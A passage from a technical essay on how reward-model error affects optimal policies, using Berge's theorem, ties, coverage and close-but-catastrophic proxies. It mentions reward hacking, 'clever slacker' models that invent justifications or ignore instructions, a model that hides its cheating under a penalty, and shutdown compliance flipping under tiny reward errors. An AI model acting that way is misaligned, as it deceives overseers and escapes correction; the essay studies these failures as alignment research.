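For finite problems the same reasoning gives a stronger result, which also covers true rewards with several optimal policies. Define the gap in a state as the difference in value between the best action and the best action that is not optimal, and let Δ be the smallest gap over all states that have a non-optimal action. Because there are finitely many states and actions, Δ is positive. If

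2e_n/(1 − γ) < Δ,

then every policy that is optimal for R_n is exactly optimal for R.

To prove this, take any state s, an action a that is truly optimal there and an action b that is not. The true value of a exceeds that of b by at least Δ. Replacing R by R_n moves each value by at most e_n/(1 − γ), so

Q_{R_n}(s, a) − Q_{R_n}(s, b) ≥ Δ − 2e_n/(1 − γ) > 0.

So b isn't optimal under R_n. The same is true of every action that isn't optimal under R, so A*(s; R_n) is a subset of A*(s; R) in every state. A policy that is optimal under R_n takes only actions from A*(s; R_n) in the states it reaches. These actions are all optimal under R, so the policy is too.

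Upper hemicontinuity already implies that such a threshold exists. Distinct actions in a finite set are at least some minimum distance apart, so once the reward model's optimal actions are close enough to truly optimal ones, they must be truly optimal themselves. The bound on action values shows how small the reward model's error must be. Below this threshold, the regret and the distance to the nearest true optimum are exactly zero, even though the reward model is still wrong.

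The threshold for e_n is Δ(1 − γ)/2. With a gap of Δ = 0.5, the uniform error e_n must be below 0.025 at γ = 0.9 and below 0.0025 at γ = 0.99.

The requirement becomes stricter as γ approaches 1 because one choice can affect every later reward. Suppose an agent chooses once between two paths that never meet again, each giving a constant reward at every step. If the values of the two choices differ by 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the rewards differ by only 0.005 per step. A reward model that underrates the better path and overrates the worse one by 0.0025 each makes the two paths look equally good. The threshold can become extremely small in environments where decisions have long-lasting effects.

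The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with responses A, B and C, the gap is 1, and γ is effectively 0 because the problem has one step. The error threshold is therefore 0.5, and the error, 1/n, is below it from n = 3. But the learned optimum is also correct at n = 1 and n = 2, because only the score of A is wrong and B remains available as a correct answer.

Developers don't know the true gap in practice, but swapping R and R_n in the proof gives a test that uses the learned gap. If an action's learned value exceeds that of every other action in the state by more than 2e_n/(1 − γ), it is the only truly optimal action there. In a one-step problem, a response is truly the best if it scores more than 2e_n above every other response. Developers still need a reliable upper bound on the uniform error, which is hard to obtain from test data alone.

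### Policies as points of a polytope

There is a geometric way to see why small errors can leave the optimum exactly right. The return is not a linear function of a policy's action probabilities when there are many steps, but it becomes linear if policies are described by how often they take each action. The occupancy measure of a policy π is the list of numbers

η_π(s, a) = Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

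where the sum runs over all times t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each entry is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The return is then

J_R(π) = Σ η_π(s, a) R(s, a),

summed over all states and actions.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape like a cube but possibly in many more dimensions. Its corners come from deterministic policies, which take a fixed action in each state. Their proof writes the occupancy measure of a randomised policy as a weighted average of two others, one from a deterministic policy and one that involves fewer choices between actions. Repeating this step eventually gives a weighted average of occupancy measures from deterministic policies only. With |S| states and |A| actions,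 the polytope has at most |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

Averaging occupancy measures is different from averaging action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues, in their paper on reward hacking, illustrate this with an agent in a hallway that can always go left or always go right. Averaging the occupancy measures of these two policies corresponds to picking a direction at random and sticking to it, while averaging their action probabilities means picking one at random again at every step.

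In the three-response example, the occupancy measure is the list of probabilities of A, B and C, so the polytope is the triangle of policies and the reward function is a direction. If a flat sheet perpendicular to that direction slides across the polytope in the direction of the reward, the last points it touches have the highest return. These points form a face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or something larger. For the true reward in the example, this face is the edge between A and B.

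A learned reward slightly tilts the direction in which return increases. Every corner outside the true optimal face has a return below the maximum by some positive amount, and there are finitely many corners, so a small enough tilt can't make any of them optimal. The new optimal face is then the old one or a smaller face within it. If the true optimum is a single corner, that corner remains the only optimum.

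Karwowski and colleagues draw this polytope for a problem with two states and two actions, where it is two-dimensional even though there are four combinations of state and action. Maximising the proxy gives the same policy as maximising the true reward until the angle between the two rewards passes a critical value. The proxy's optimal policy then jumps to another corner.

The corners provide another threshold. Every learned optimum is truly optimal if 2e_n/(1 − γ) is less than the smallest positive regret of any deterministic policy. This condition can be much stricter than the one based on action values. Suppose a state occurs only at the start, with probability 0.001, and the wrong action there has a value 0.5 below the right one. A policy that is wrong only in that state has a regret of 0.0005, so at γ = 0.9 the regret condition requires e_n to be below 0.000025. If no other state has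 a smaller gap, the action-value condition requires only that e_n be below 0.025, because it compares actions within the state, regardless of how rarely the state occurs.

### Why hackable rewards can still have the right optima

Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackability seems to conflict with these guarantees. A learned reward will almost never rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, so they conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized".

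The polytope shows why hackability is so common. Two reward functions that rank policies differently point in different directions within it, so there is always a wedge of directions in which one return rises while the other falls. The angle of this wedge equals the angle between the rewards. A policy inside the polytope can move a short way in any direction, including those in the wedge. As the learned reward improves, the wedge narrows, but it disappears only when the two directions coincide.

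Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds if we consider only policies whose return is within ε of the best, for any ε > 0. The result therefore applies even if a competent training algorithm only produces policies with a high learned return. However small ε is, the policies within ε of the best fill a region with some volume, and the argument about the wedge works inside any such region.

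The exact optima, however, form a single face of the polytope. Unless the reward gives every policy the same return, that face has no volume, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem concerns the ordering of all policies, or of all policies in some region, while upper hemicontinuity concerns only which policies rank first. A learned reward can misorder infinitely many pairs of policies and still rank only true optima first.

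The regret bound limits the loss for policies that are only close to optimal. If a pair of rewards is hackable, some change of policy raises the learned return and lowers the true return, but the loss in true return is at most 2e_n/(1 − γ). In the three-response example at n = 10, the worst such changes go from always answering B to a mixture of A and C with barely more learned return. They lower the true return by at most 1/11, or about 0.09, and at n = 100 the figure is about 0.01. The definition of hackability doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so both cases count as hackable, just as a proxy that leads to disaster does. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, and suggest counting only misordered pairs of policies whose true returns differ by more than some ε. Under that definition, a learned reward stops being hackable once 2e_n/(1 − γ) is no larger than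 ε.

Hackability can also disappear when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward function and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is a second reward function that is not constant on the set, ranks the policies differently from the first, and is unhackable with respect to it. Deterministic policies form such a finite set. Once 2e_n/(1 − γ) is smaller than the smallest non-zero difference between their true returns, the learned reward can't reverse the order of any two of them. It can only break ties, as it does between A and B, which doesn't count as hacking.

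Experiments with imperfect proxies also suggest that hackability often does no visible harm. Karwowski and colleagues generated many small decision problems with pairs of random rewards, treating one reward in each pair as the true one. They blended the two in varying proportions to make proxies, then optimised each proxy with increasing intensity. In 19.3% of the runs, the true return rose and then fell. The other runs showed no such drop, although such proxies are generally hackable.

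The objection still holds when the error is large or doesn't shrink. Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Under that proxy, cleaning only the attic is optimal, though it leaves the other two rooms dirty. More data about the attic would not help, because the reward for the other rooms would still be missing. The learned reward would not converge to the true one, so neither Berge's theorem nor a shrinking regret bound would apply.

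## Why does lower hemicontinuity fail, and what is lost?

Upper hemicontinuity keeps policies that are optimal under the learned reward close to policies that are optimal under the true reward. Lower hemicontinuity would also keep every truly optimal policy close to one that is optimal under the learned reward, but it fails whenever two truly optimal policies behave differently. The example with three responses shows how this happens.

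### The alternating example

In this example, the learned optimum alternates forever between always answering B and always answering A, while every mixture of the two is optimal under R. A mixture that answers A with probability p is at distance p from always B and 1 − p from always A, so the learned optima never approach it as n grows. The results for the four claims about convergence are as follows.

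| Claim | Does it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regret vanishes | Yes | No learned optimum ever answers C |
| The policies approach the true optima | Yes | Always A and always B are both true optima |
| The policies settle | No | Consecutive policies are at distance 1 |
| The whole set comes right | No | The mixtures never have a learned optimum close by |

The alternating sign matters only for the third claim, and the fourth fails without it. Each reward function can be treated as a point with three coordinates, the scores of A, B and C. The points where A and B score the same form a plane, and R lies on it. For reward functions near R, A is the only optimum on one side of the plane and B is the only optimum on the other. A learned reward keeps the whole optimal set only if its errors on A and B are exactly equal.

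*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives an example with a single parameter. An agent at position x receives the reward cx, so it should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. A small change in c affects the optimal policy only if c is near zero. At c = 0 the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal.

### Making one tied action the only optimum

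In a problem with many steps, changing one reward also changes the value of every earlier state, which could affect how other actions compare. Xu avoids this by choosing the action values first and then finding a reward function that produces them. The argument below assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that a_1 and a_2 tie for best in state s_0 under R, perhaps along with other actions.

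1. Raise the value of a_2 in s_0 by a small amount ε and leave every other action value alone. Call the new values Q_ε.
2. Solve the Bellman equation for the reward: R_ε(s, a) = Q_ε(s, a) − γ E[ max Q_ε(s′, a′) ]. For a given reward the Bellman equation has only one solution, so Q_ε are the true action values under R_ε.
3. Compare R_ε with R. The new reward gives a_2 a bonus of ε in s_0 and subtracts γε P(s_0 | s, a) from every action a that may lead to s_0. The subtraction cancels the extra value that s_0 now has, so nothing changes in other states. No reward moves by more than ε, and R_ε tends to R as ε shrinks.
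4. Under R_ε, a_2 beats every action it used to tie with by ε, and it beats the other actions by at least as much as before. It is the only optimal action in s_0 for every ε > 0.

An arbitrarily small change therefore shrinks the optimal set in s_0 to a single action. When there are infinitely many actions, Xu replaces the single raised value in step 1 with a continuous bump that equals 1 at a_2 and 0 at the other tied actions.

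The same is possible for a whole policy at once, because Skalse and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimum of some reward function. Let π be a deterministic policy that is optimal for R, and let S be a reward function that has π as its only optimum. For any ε > 0, every other policy does worse than π under R + εS, because it does no better under R and worse under S. So an arbitrarily small error can make any deterministic optimum of R the only optimum. It can't do this for a mixture of two policies. Return is linear in the occupancy measure, so a mixture is optimal only if both policies are, which requires the error to preserve their tie exactly.

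These constructions show that ties cause the failure. In *Typical Uniqueness in Ergodic Optimization*, Jenkinson, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that ties are the only cause in a closely related setting. The goal of ergodic optimisation is to find the highest long-run average of a function f in a dynamical system. The probability distributions that the dynamics leave unchanged correspond to occupancy measures, and f corresponds to the reward. The set of maximising distributions is lower hemicontinuous at f exactly when f has only one maximising distribution.

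Their proof carries over to policies with little change. Suppose π_1 and π_2 are both optimal for R but have different occupancy measures. Then some reward function S gives π_1 a higher return than π_2. The policies with a lower return than π_1 under S form an open set that contains π_2. For every ε > 0, π_1 has a higher return than all of them under R + εS, so none of them is optimal for that reward, which contradicts lower hemicontinuity at R. Conversely, if all optimal policies behave alike in the states they reach, upper hemicontinuity forces the learned optima to behave that way too. In a finite problem, Π* is therefore lower hemicontinuous at R exactly when optimal behaviour is unique in this sense.

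### Why no selection rule is continuous at a tie

Xu shows that two natural rules for picking a single optimal policy for each reward function fail to avoid the jump.

The first rule picks one optimal action in each state. If it picks a_1 in s_0 under R, the construction above gives rewards that converge to R but under which the rule must pick a_2, so the policy jumps by a distance of 1.

The other rule randomises evenly over the optimal actions. With m tied actions, it gives each of them probability 1/m under R and gives a_2 probability 1 under R_ε. The distance between these two policies, also known as the total variation distance, is then

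½ [ (1 − 1/m) + (m − 1) · 1/m ] = (m − 1)/m.

That is 1/2 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten, and it doesn't shrink with ε.

Randomising evenly over the m actions tied under R gives the smallest worst-case jump of any selection rule. Any rule gives at least one of these actions probability 1/m or less. A small error in favour of that action raises its probability to 1, so the policy jumps by at least (m − 1)/m. Since m is at least 2, this jump is at least 1/2, so no selection rule is continuous at such a tie.

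A correspondence can fail to be lower hemicontinuous and still allow a continuous rule for choosing a point from each set. The correspondence F from Wilkins's notes equals [1, 2] for negative x and [0, 3] otherwise. It isn't lower hemicontinuous at zero, yet the rule "always pick 1.5" is continuous. Such a rule exists because F is the same set, [1, 2], for every negative x. With rewards, errors in different directions shrink the optimal set to different points. A continuous rule would have to choose all of those points at R, so none exists.

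A rule can still be continuous along one sequence of learned rewards. If the learned reward always overrates A slightly, "pick A whenever it is optimal" gives the same policy for every n and in the limit. To choose such a rule, the developer would need to know the direction of the error in advance, and could then correct the error instead.

### What a broken tie costs

If R captures everything the designers care about, the failure of lower hemicontinuity does not reduce return. The regret bound holds whether or not there are ties. The optima that disappear from the learned set were no better than the ones that remain.

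Predictability does suffer. Suppose a developer tests one version of an assistant and finds that it explains its answers before stating them. If answering first is equally good under R, a reward model trained on new comparisons may lead to a version that reverses the order. Software that reads the first line of each response may then stop working, even though both versions have zero regret.

Xu argues that this matters more for language models than for a game such as Go, where moves are only a means to winning. Users read a model's text directly, so the policy itself is the product. That is a good reason to care about which optimum training selects. But if users prefer one of two texts that R scores equally, R omits something they value and, strictly speaking, is not the true reward.

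The same goes for any other valued property on which tied policies differ. Let g(π) be a continuous measure of a policy, such as the probability that the system complies with an instruction to shut down. Upper hemicontinuity implies that as the error vanishes, any limit of g(π_n) lies between the lowest and highest values of g among the true optima. If every true optimum complies, learned optima will comply in the limit, but if only some do, the theorem doesn't determine whether learned optima will.

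Suppose a system has finished its task when an operator tells it to shut down. R scores only the task, so complying and carrying on get the same reward. An error of 0.001 in the learned reward can then change the probability of compliance from 1 to 0. The odds may also be uneven. If there are nine ways of carrying on and one way of complying, and the errors in the ten scores are independent and identically distributed, complying scores highest only 10% of the time. Real errors are correlated, so this figure is only an illustration. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) uses a similar idea of counting options to argue that, in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions favour keeping options open.

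Designers who value compliance can include it in the reward. A bonus of 0.1 for complying turns the tie into a gap of 0.1, and in this one-step choice any uniform error below 0.05 then leaves compliance as the only learned optimum. Learning the original R more accurately would not have helped, because R rewards complying and not complying equally.

A smaller optimal set also limits what an agent can do without loss. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) describes a problem in which optimal actions lead to state 1, so the agent can visit that state at any time without loss. After an arbitrarily small change to the model, the agent can reach state 1 only by acting suboptimally. The paper studies agents that learn by trial and error, and its lower bound on their regret jumps along with the optimal set. When a tie is lost, such an agent may have to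 give up more reward to gather information, even though the highest achievable return barely changes.

### The "clever slacker"

Xu also uses the theory to explain a more damaging kind of behaviour. A "clever slacker" is a model that gives correct answers but ignores the user's other instructions, or that reaches the answer by a shortcut and then invents a justification. Xu writes the true reward as a sum,

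R_true = R_train + R_missing,

where training uses only the first term. Suppose a policy is optimal for R_train and reaches a state where some action is also optimal for R_train but would earn more of the missing reward. The policy is then strictly suboptimal for R_true. The proof compares the two actions: switching costs nothing under R_train and gains something under R_missing, so it raises the true return.

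The proposition is correct, but it doesn't describe a failure of lower hemicontinuity. Suppose a user asks for an answer in a particular format. Response F is correct and in that format, P is correct but in plain text, and W is wrong. The training reward R_train is 1 for F and P and 0 for W, and the missing reward adds 0.5 for F. However precisely a reward model learns R_train, it may lead to a policy that always answers P, with a true regret of 0.5. The learned reward converges to R_train, so its uniform error with respect to R_true tends to 0.5, and Berge's theorem doesn't apply to optima for R_true.

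The tie between F and P makes the choice between them arbitrary, but slacking doesn't depend on the tie. Suppose the training reward of P were 1.1, perhaps because the labellers find plain text slightly easier to read, and the true rewards were 1.5, 1.1 and 0. P would then be the only optimum of the training reward, so Π* would be both upper and lower hemicontinuous there. Every sufficiently accurate model of that reward would lead to the policy "always P", with a regret of 0.4.

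Much of the evidence that Xu gathers fits this reading. In one set of experiments, reinforcement learning for correct answers raised the Qwen2.5-7B model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 13.59% to 28.39%, but the share of queries on which it met all of the user's constraints fell from 15.95% to 10.48%. The reward was incomplete because it measured only correctness. In another case, a penalty for suspicious reasoning led a model to hide its cheating. Xu interprets this as a jump between policies but concedes that the size of the change in reward is unknown. A large change in reward can produce a large change in behaviour even where the map from one to the other is continuous. To demonstrate a discontinuity, an experiment would have to shrink the change in reward and find that the change in behaviour doesn't shrink with it.

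For the slacker, the developer has to add the missing component, for example by asking labellers to check the format. If R_n then converges to R_true, the regret vanishes. When F and P really are equally good, however, there is no regret to remove.

Developers can also use the discontinuity. Xu's "tie-breaker" proposition states that for every ε > 0 there is a reward function within ε of R that makes a chosen tied action strictly better than another. If F and P tie exactly, any positive bonus for the requested format makes F better, and in theory the policy switches completely to F instead of drifting towards it.

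Xu's example of a tie-breaker in practice is a method for controlling the length of a model's reasoning. It gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for every token by which the reasoning misses a target length. The penalty breaks ties between equally accurate lines of reasoning, but it is also large enough to trade accuracy against length. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, and a gain of one percentage point in the chance of a correct answer offsets a deviation of only about 33 tokens. A bonus or penalty acts purely as a tie-breaker only if it is too small to outweigh any real difference in the original reward.

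### How common are exact ties?

In a finite problem, almost no reward function has a tie between policies that behave differently. Let x and x′ be the distinct occupancy measures of two deterministic policies. The policies tie when (x − x′) · R = 0, and the reward functions R that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which has zero volume. There are finitely many pairs of deterministic policies, so all these hyperplanes together also have zero volume. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses this argument to show that if a reward function is drawn from any continuous distribution, the chance of a tie for first place is zero.

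Ties are equally rare when the environment varies instead of the reward. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) treats the difference in value between two policies as a function of the environment. This function is real analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. The paper concludes that the optimal policy is unique except on a set of environments of measure zero.

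For problems with infinitely many states or actions, the counterpart is topological and rests on a theorem that M. K. Fort proved around 1950. *Ergodic Optimization with Linear Constraints* (2026) states it for correspondences with non-empty compact values in a metric space. If such a correspondence is upper hemicontinuous, it is also lower hemicontinuous at every point of a residual set, meaning one that contains the intersection of countably many dense open sets. In a complete space of reward functions, a residual set is dense. Berge's theorem makes the set of maximisers upper hemicontinuous everywhere, so by Fort's theorem it is fully continuous at "most" parameter values.

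Jenkinson and colleagues show that a typical function has a single maximising distribution by combining Fort's theorem with their own result that continuity and uniqueness coincide. They also show that if the set of feasible distributions has countably many extreme points (the counterpart of corners), then countably many hyperplanes cover all the exceptions, which are the functions with ties. The finite case above has the same structure.

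*Essential Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games* (2020) applies Fort's theorem to games among very many interchangeable players, with finitely many states and actions. An equilibrium is essential if every sufficiently similar game has an equilibrium close to it. A unique equilibrium is always essential, and the games whose equilibria are all essential form a dense set. By the same definition, none of the optimal policies in the three-response example is essential, because for each of them a small error makes a distant policy the only optimum.

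Ties can be hard to avoid even though they form a set of measure zero. A reward function that changes continuously into one with different optimal behaviour must pass through a tie. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that the same happens when the reward stays fixed and the discount factor γ changes. At a value of γ where the optimal policy shifts, the old and new optimal sets overlap. For example, an agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and 2 at the next step should take the 1 if γ is below 0.5 and wait if γ is above 0.5, and the two choices tie at 0.5. For a given reward function and pair of policies, ties occur either at every γ or at no more than 2|S| − 1 values between 0 and 1, where |S| is the number of states.

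### Ties by construction

The measure-zero results assume that the reward can vary freely in every direction, but designers don't choose rewards that way. Xu points out that a pass/fail reward gives the same score to every line of reasoning that ends in the correct answer. The difference between the rewards of any two correct solutions is therefore zero for every question, which is the exception that the analytic argument allows for. Similarly, any true reward that depends only on meaning gives equal scores to different wordings of the same answer.

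*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how reward models handle such cases. One part of the benchmark contains 102 prompts with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the margin between the two groups exceeds the spread among the correct answers. The 21 leading models listed in the paper scored from 67.2 to 90.6 out of 100 on this part.

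These are criteria for low regret. A model that scores red at 1.01, the other six colours at 1 and everything else at 0 would fully satisfy them, and a policy that maximised its score would always answer "red". A policy that chose evenly among the seven colours under the true reward would jump by 6/7, or about 0.86. Malik and colleagues include the condition on the spread so that training pushes harder towards correctness than towards less diversity. This is sensible when training stops early, but full maximisation still leads to a policy that always answers "red".

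Reward models also break ties between equivalent wordings. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the prompts and responses of an older benchmark in 28 ways meant to preserve the meaning or the correct ranking. When they paraphrased both the prompt and the responses, the accuracy of a reward model with standard training fell by 5.0 percentage points on ordinary chat and by 11.8 on safety questions. A paraphrase can reverse a ranking only if it changes the difference between two scores, so the model must have given some equivalent wordings different rewards. Wu and colleagues then trained a model to give paraphrases similar scores. The losses shrank to 1.4 points on chat and 3.9 on safety, but the loss on reasoning questions rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5.

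Some errors of this kind do more than break ties. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that judge whether a recorded behaviour fulfils an instruction. When the instruction switched between describing the action and describing the goal, models such as Gemini2.5-flash-lite and Llama4-scout changed their verdict between failure and success on more than half of the recordings. Dedicated reward models were much more consistent. An error that turns failure into success can make a bad policy optimal, and so reduce return as well as predictability.

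The format of the scores affects how often a learned reward contains exact ties. *IdeaReward* (2026) compares 21 evaluators of research ideas. Language models that could give only whole-number ratings often produced exact ties in more than 40–60% of comparisons, while the paper's own reward models, which give decimal scores, did so in at most 1.14%. The paper treats fewer ties as better, which makes sense if the ideas differ in quality. But when responses are equally good, decimal scores almost always produce an arbitrary winner. Rounding to whole numbers would restore the tie between A and B in the running example from n = 3 on, but in other problems it would also give the same score to responses that differ by almost a full point.

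### Near-ties

This kind of instability can occur in practice even without an exact tie. Suppose the true reward of B is 0.999 instead of 1, and the learned score of A alternates as before. Always A is now the only true optimum, so Π* is lower hemicontinuous at R and the learned policies must converge to it. But they still switch to B at every odd n up to 999 and settle only from n = 1,000. Unlike in an exact tie, each switch to B incurs a regret of 0.001.

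Resolving such a gap takes many human comparisons. If N people compare two almost equally good responses, the typical error in the estimated difference is about 2/√N. With 100,000 comparisons and a gap of 0.001, the worse response still comes out ahead in the estimate about 44% of the time. Reducing the typical error to the size of the gap takes about 4 million comparisons of this one pair.

Near-ties also become more common as the number of possible responses grows. If the true rewards of K responses are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best and the second best is 1/(K + 1). With 1,000 responses the gap averages about 0.001, although the chance of an exact tie is zero. A language model chooses among far more texts, many of which differ only in wording. So even where the true optimum is unique, the reward model's error may have to be extremely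 small before the learned policy reliably chooses it.

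## In what sense must the learned reward come closer?

Berge's theorem applies to learned rewards when their uniform error tends to zero. Xu builds this requirement into the definitions by defining the distance between two reward functions as their largest difference over all states and actions. Training and testing, however, use only averages over the data. The average error can tend to zero while the largest error does not shrink, and a policy that maximises the learned reward may lead to exactly the states and actions where that largest error occurs.

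### A mistake that moves

Suppose a prompt has infinitely many possible responses, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Response 0 is correct and has a true reward of 1, and the others are wrong and have a true reward of 0. For n ≥ 1, the n-th reward model gives every response its true reward except response n, which it gives a 2. In the data, response k has probability 1/2^(k+1), so half of the data consists of response 0, a quarter of response 1, and so on.

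The average error of the n-th model is 2 · 1/2^(n+1) = 1/2^n, which tends to zero. But the only policy that maximises R_n always answers n, so its regret is 1 for every n.

| n | Share of response n in the data | Average error | Uniform error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 | 2 | 1 |

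Testing on fresh data would rarely reveal the problem. At n = 20, a test set of 10,000 responses has about a 0.5% chance of containing response 20, and if it doesn't, the measured error is exactly zero.

The learned rewards converge to R at every response, because each response gets a wrong score from only one model in the sequence. This pointwise convergence isn't enough, since the policy changes along with the model. The proof of Berge's theorem requires R_n to be accurate at whatever response π_n chooses, and only uniform convergence ensures that.

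### Finite sets, in principle and in practice

On a fixed finite set of responses that all have positive probability in the data, the example can't occur. Let p_min be the smallest of these probabilities. The response with the largest error contributes at least p_min · e_n to the average error, so

e_n ≤ E_D |R_n − R| / p_min.

If the average error tends to zero, so does the uniform error, and all the earlier guarantees apply in the limit.

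For any particular reward model, however, the bound is usually far too weak to be useful. If the average error is 0.001 and the smallest probability is 0.000001, the uniform error can be as large as 1,000. This happens when a model scores every response correctly except the rarest, which it overrates by 1,000. To guarantee a uniform error of at most 0.01 with the same data distribution, developers would need an average error of 0.00000001.

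The problem is much worse for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 texts of exactly 100 tokens, so at least one has a probability of 10^−470 or less. If some responses have no chance of appearing in the data, the average error does not limit the errors on those responses.

### Why maximisation finds the errors

A rare error would matter little if the policy came across it only as often as the data does. But return is linear in the reward, so

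J_{R_n}(π) = J_R(π) + J_{R_n − R}(π).

A policy that maximises the learned return maximises the sum of its true return and the return from the reward model's errors, so a point of overestimation counts as much as a point of true reward.

The more responses there are, the more likely the reward model is to greatly overrate at least one. Suppose one correct response has a reward of 1 and 10,000 wrong ones have a reward of 0. The reward model scores the correct response accurately and overrates each wrong response by 2 with probability 0.001, independently of the rest. The expected error on a wrong response is only 0.002, but the chance that the model overrates none of them is about 1 in 22,000, so a policy that maximises the learned reward almost certainly gives a wrong answer.

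*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) contains a similar result for agents that train in a learned simulator of their environment. It shows that finding the policy for which the simulator is most misleading is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, with the simulator's one-step error as the reward. The paper proposes running this policy to collect data where the simulator is least accurate. Otherwise, developers face a circular problem, because a good guarantee requires data on how policies that exploit the simulator behave, and developers don't know in advance what those policies do.

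### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the data represents the behaviour of a given policy. For a single prompt, let D(y) be the probability of response y in the data, and define

C(π) = max π(y)/D(y),

where the maximum runs over all responses. The policy encounters each error at most C(π) times as often as the data does, so

|J_{R_n}(π) − J_R(π)| ≤ C(π) · E_D |R_n − R|.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound with the same two quantities, the error on the training data and a coverage coefficient, which it calls an "amplification factor". In the moving-error example, the average error is 1/2^n, and the policy that always answers n has a coefficient of 2^(n+1). The coefficient grows as fast as the average error shrinks, so their product stays at 2, which is exactly how much R_n overrates the policy.

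Combining this bound with the earlier decomposition of regret gives

Reg(π_n) ≤ [C(π*) + C(π_n)] · E_D |R_n − R|,

where π* is a truly optimal policy. The first coefficient is often moderate, because data from a competent model usually includes good responses. In the example it is always 2. The trouble comes from C(π_n), because developers don't know what π_n will do until they have trained it.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* shows how to remove the dependence on π_n. Let m be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on the data, after subtracting its average error for each prompt. If the policy picks the response with the highest learned reward, its regret is at most 2m√(C − 1), where C is the largest value of 1/D(y) over all responses that some candidate reward function would rank first, averaged over prompts. A pessimistic policy subtracts a penalty from the learned return, with larger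 penalties for responses that are rare in the data. Its regret is at most 2m√(C* − 1), where C* is the average of 1/D(y) for the truly optimal response alone.

The second bound can be far smaller than the first. Suppose m = 0.01, the best response makes up 10% of the data, and the rarest response that might look best makes up one millionth. The first bound is then about 20 and the second is 0.06. In the moving-error example, the pessimistic rule picks the correct response for every n ≥ 2, because response n is so rare that its penalty nearly cancels its score of 2. But to use the rule, the developer must know D and have a good upper bound on m, and the paper says both may be hard to obtain.

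Learning from comparisons has the same weakness. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards that are linear in known features of the response. They show that the usual Bradley–Terry fit converges to the true reward with an error of order 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They also construct cases in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Both results hold because their measure of error gives little weight to reward differences that few comparisons test. In the same cases, a pessimistic policy achieves a regret of order 1/√n.

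Developers can also improve coverage by choosing which responses to label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers training with a penalty for drifting from a starting model. It bounds the regret using the reward model's error on the labelled responses and a coverage factor. The error is bounded if rewards are bounded, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large. The paper therefore chooses a distribution of responses to label that keeps the coverage factor small.

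### Close but catastrophic proxies

The moving-error example relies on an infinite list of responses, which is not compact. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that rules out this lack of compactness as the explanation. It represents states of the world as points in the compact cube [0, 1]^n. A value function is a continuous function on the cube with minimum 0 and maximum 1. Humans have one such function, f, and an AI system has another, g, after training.

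They count g as a close proxy for f if

P( |g(x) − f(x)| > α ) < β

when x comes from some sampling distribution with a density. In words, the two functions rarely differ by more than a small tolerance. The theorem states that for every f, and for every α and β between 0 and 1, there is a close proxy that is catastrophic. This means that any procedure that concentrates more and more probability on the states where g is highest drives the expected value of f down to 0, the worst possible level.

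The construction has four steps.

1. Cut off the extremes of f, so that its values stay between λ and 1 − λ, where λ is the smaller of α/2 and 1/4. This changes f by at most α/2 anywhere.
2. Pick a state b with f(b) = 0, and add a narrow spike that rises to 1 at b.
3. Add a second narrow spike that falls to 0 at some other state. Its only purpose is to make g reach 0, as every value function in this class must.
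4. Narrow both spikes until the sampling distribution gives them a total probability below β.

The resulting g differs from f by more than α only inside the spikes, so it counts as a close proxy. But g's only maximum is at b, one of the worst states under f.

The theorem doesn't contradict Berge's. The average error is at most α + β, so it tends to zero as α and β do. But g(b) = 1 and f(b) = 0, so the uniform error is 1 for every α and β, the largest possible for functions with values between 0 and 1. If average error is the distance between value functions, joint continuity fails because the proxies converge to f while their value at the fixed state b stays at 1 instead of approaching 0. Berge's other two hypotheses hold because the set of states is compact and never changes.

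Limiting how steep value functions can be would rule out very narrow spikes. Suppose neither f nor g can change by more than 10 per unit of distance. If they differ by 1 at some state, they differ by more than 0.5 at every state within 0.025 of it. On the interval from 0 to 1, at least 2.5% of uniformly drawn test states would fall in this neighbourhood. But in 100 dimensions the same neighbourhood has a volume below 10^−160, so a uniformly drawn test state would almost never fall in it.

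Cross and colleagues also prove a finite version. If humans consider no state perfect, and the only requirement is that g differ from f on at most a fraction β of the states, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. So a single wrong value is enough. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings:

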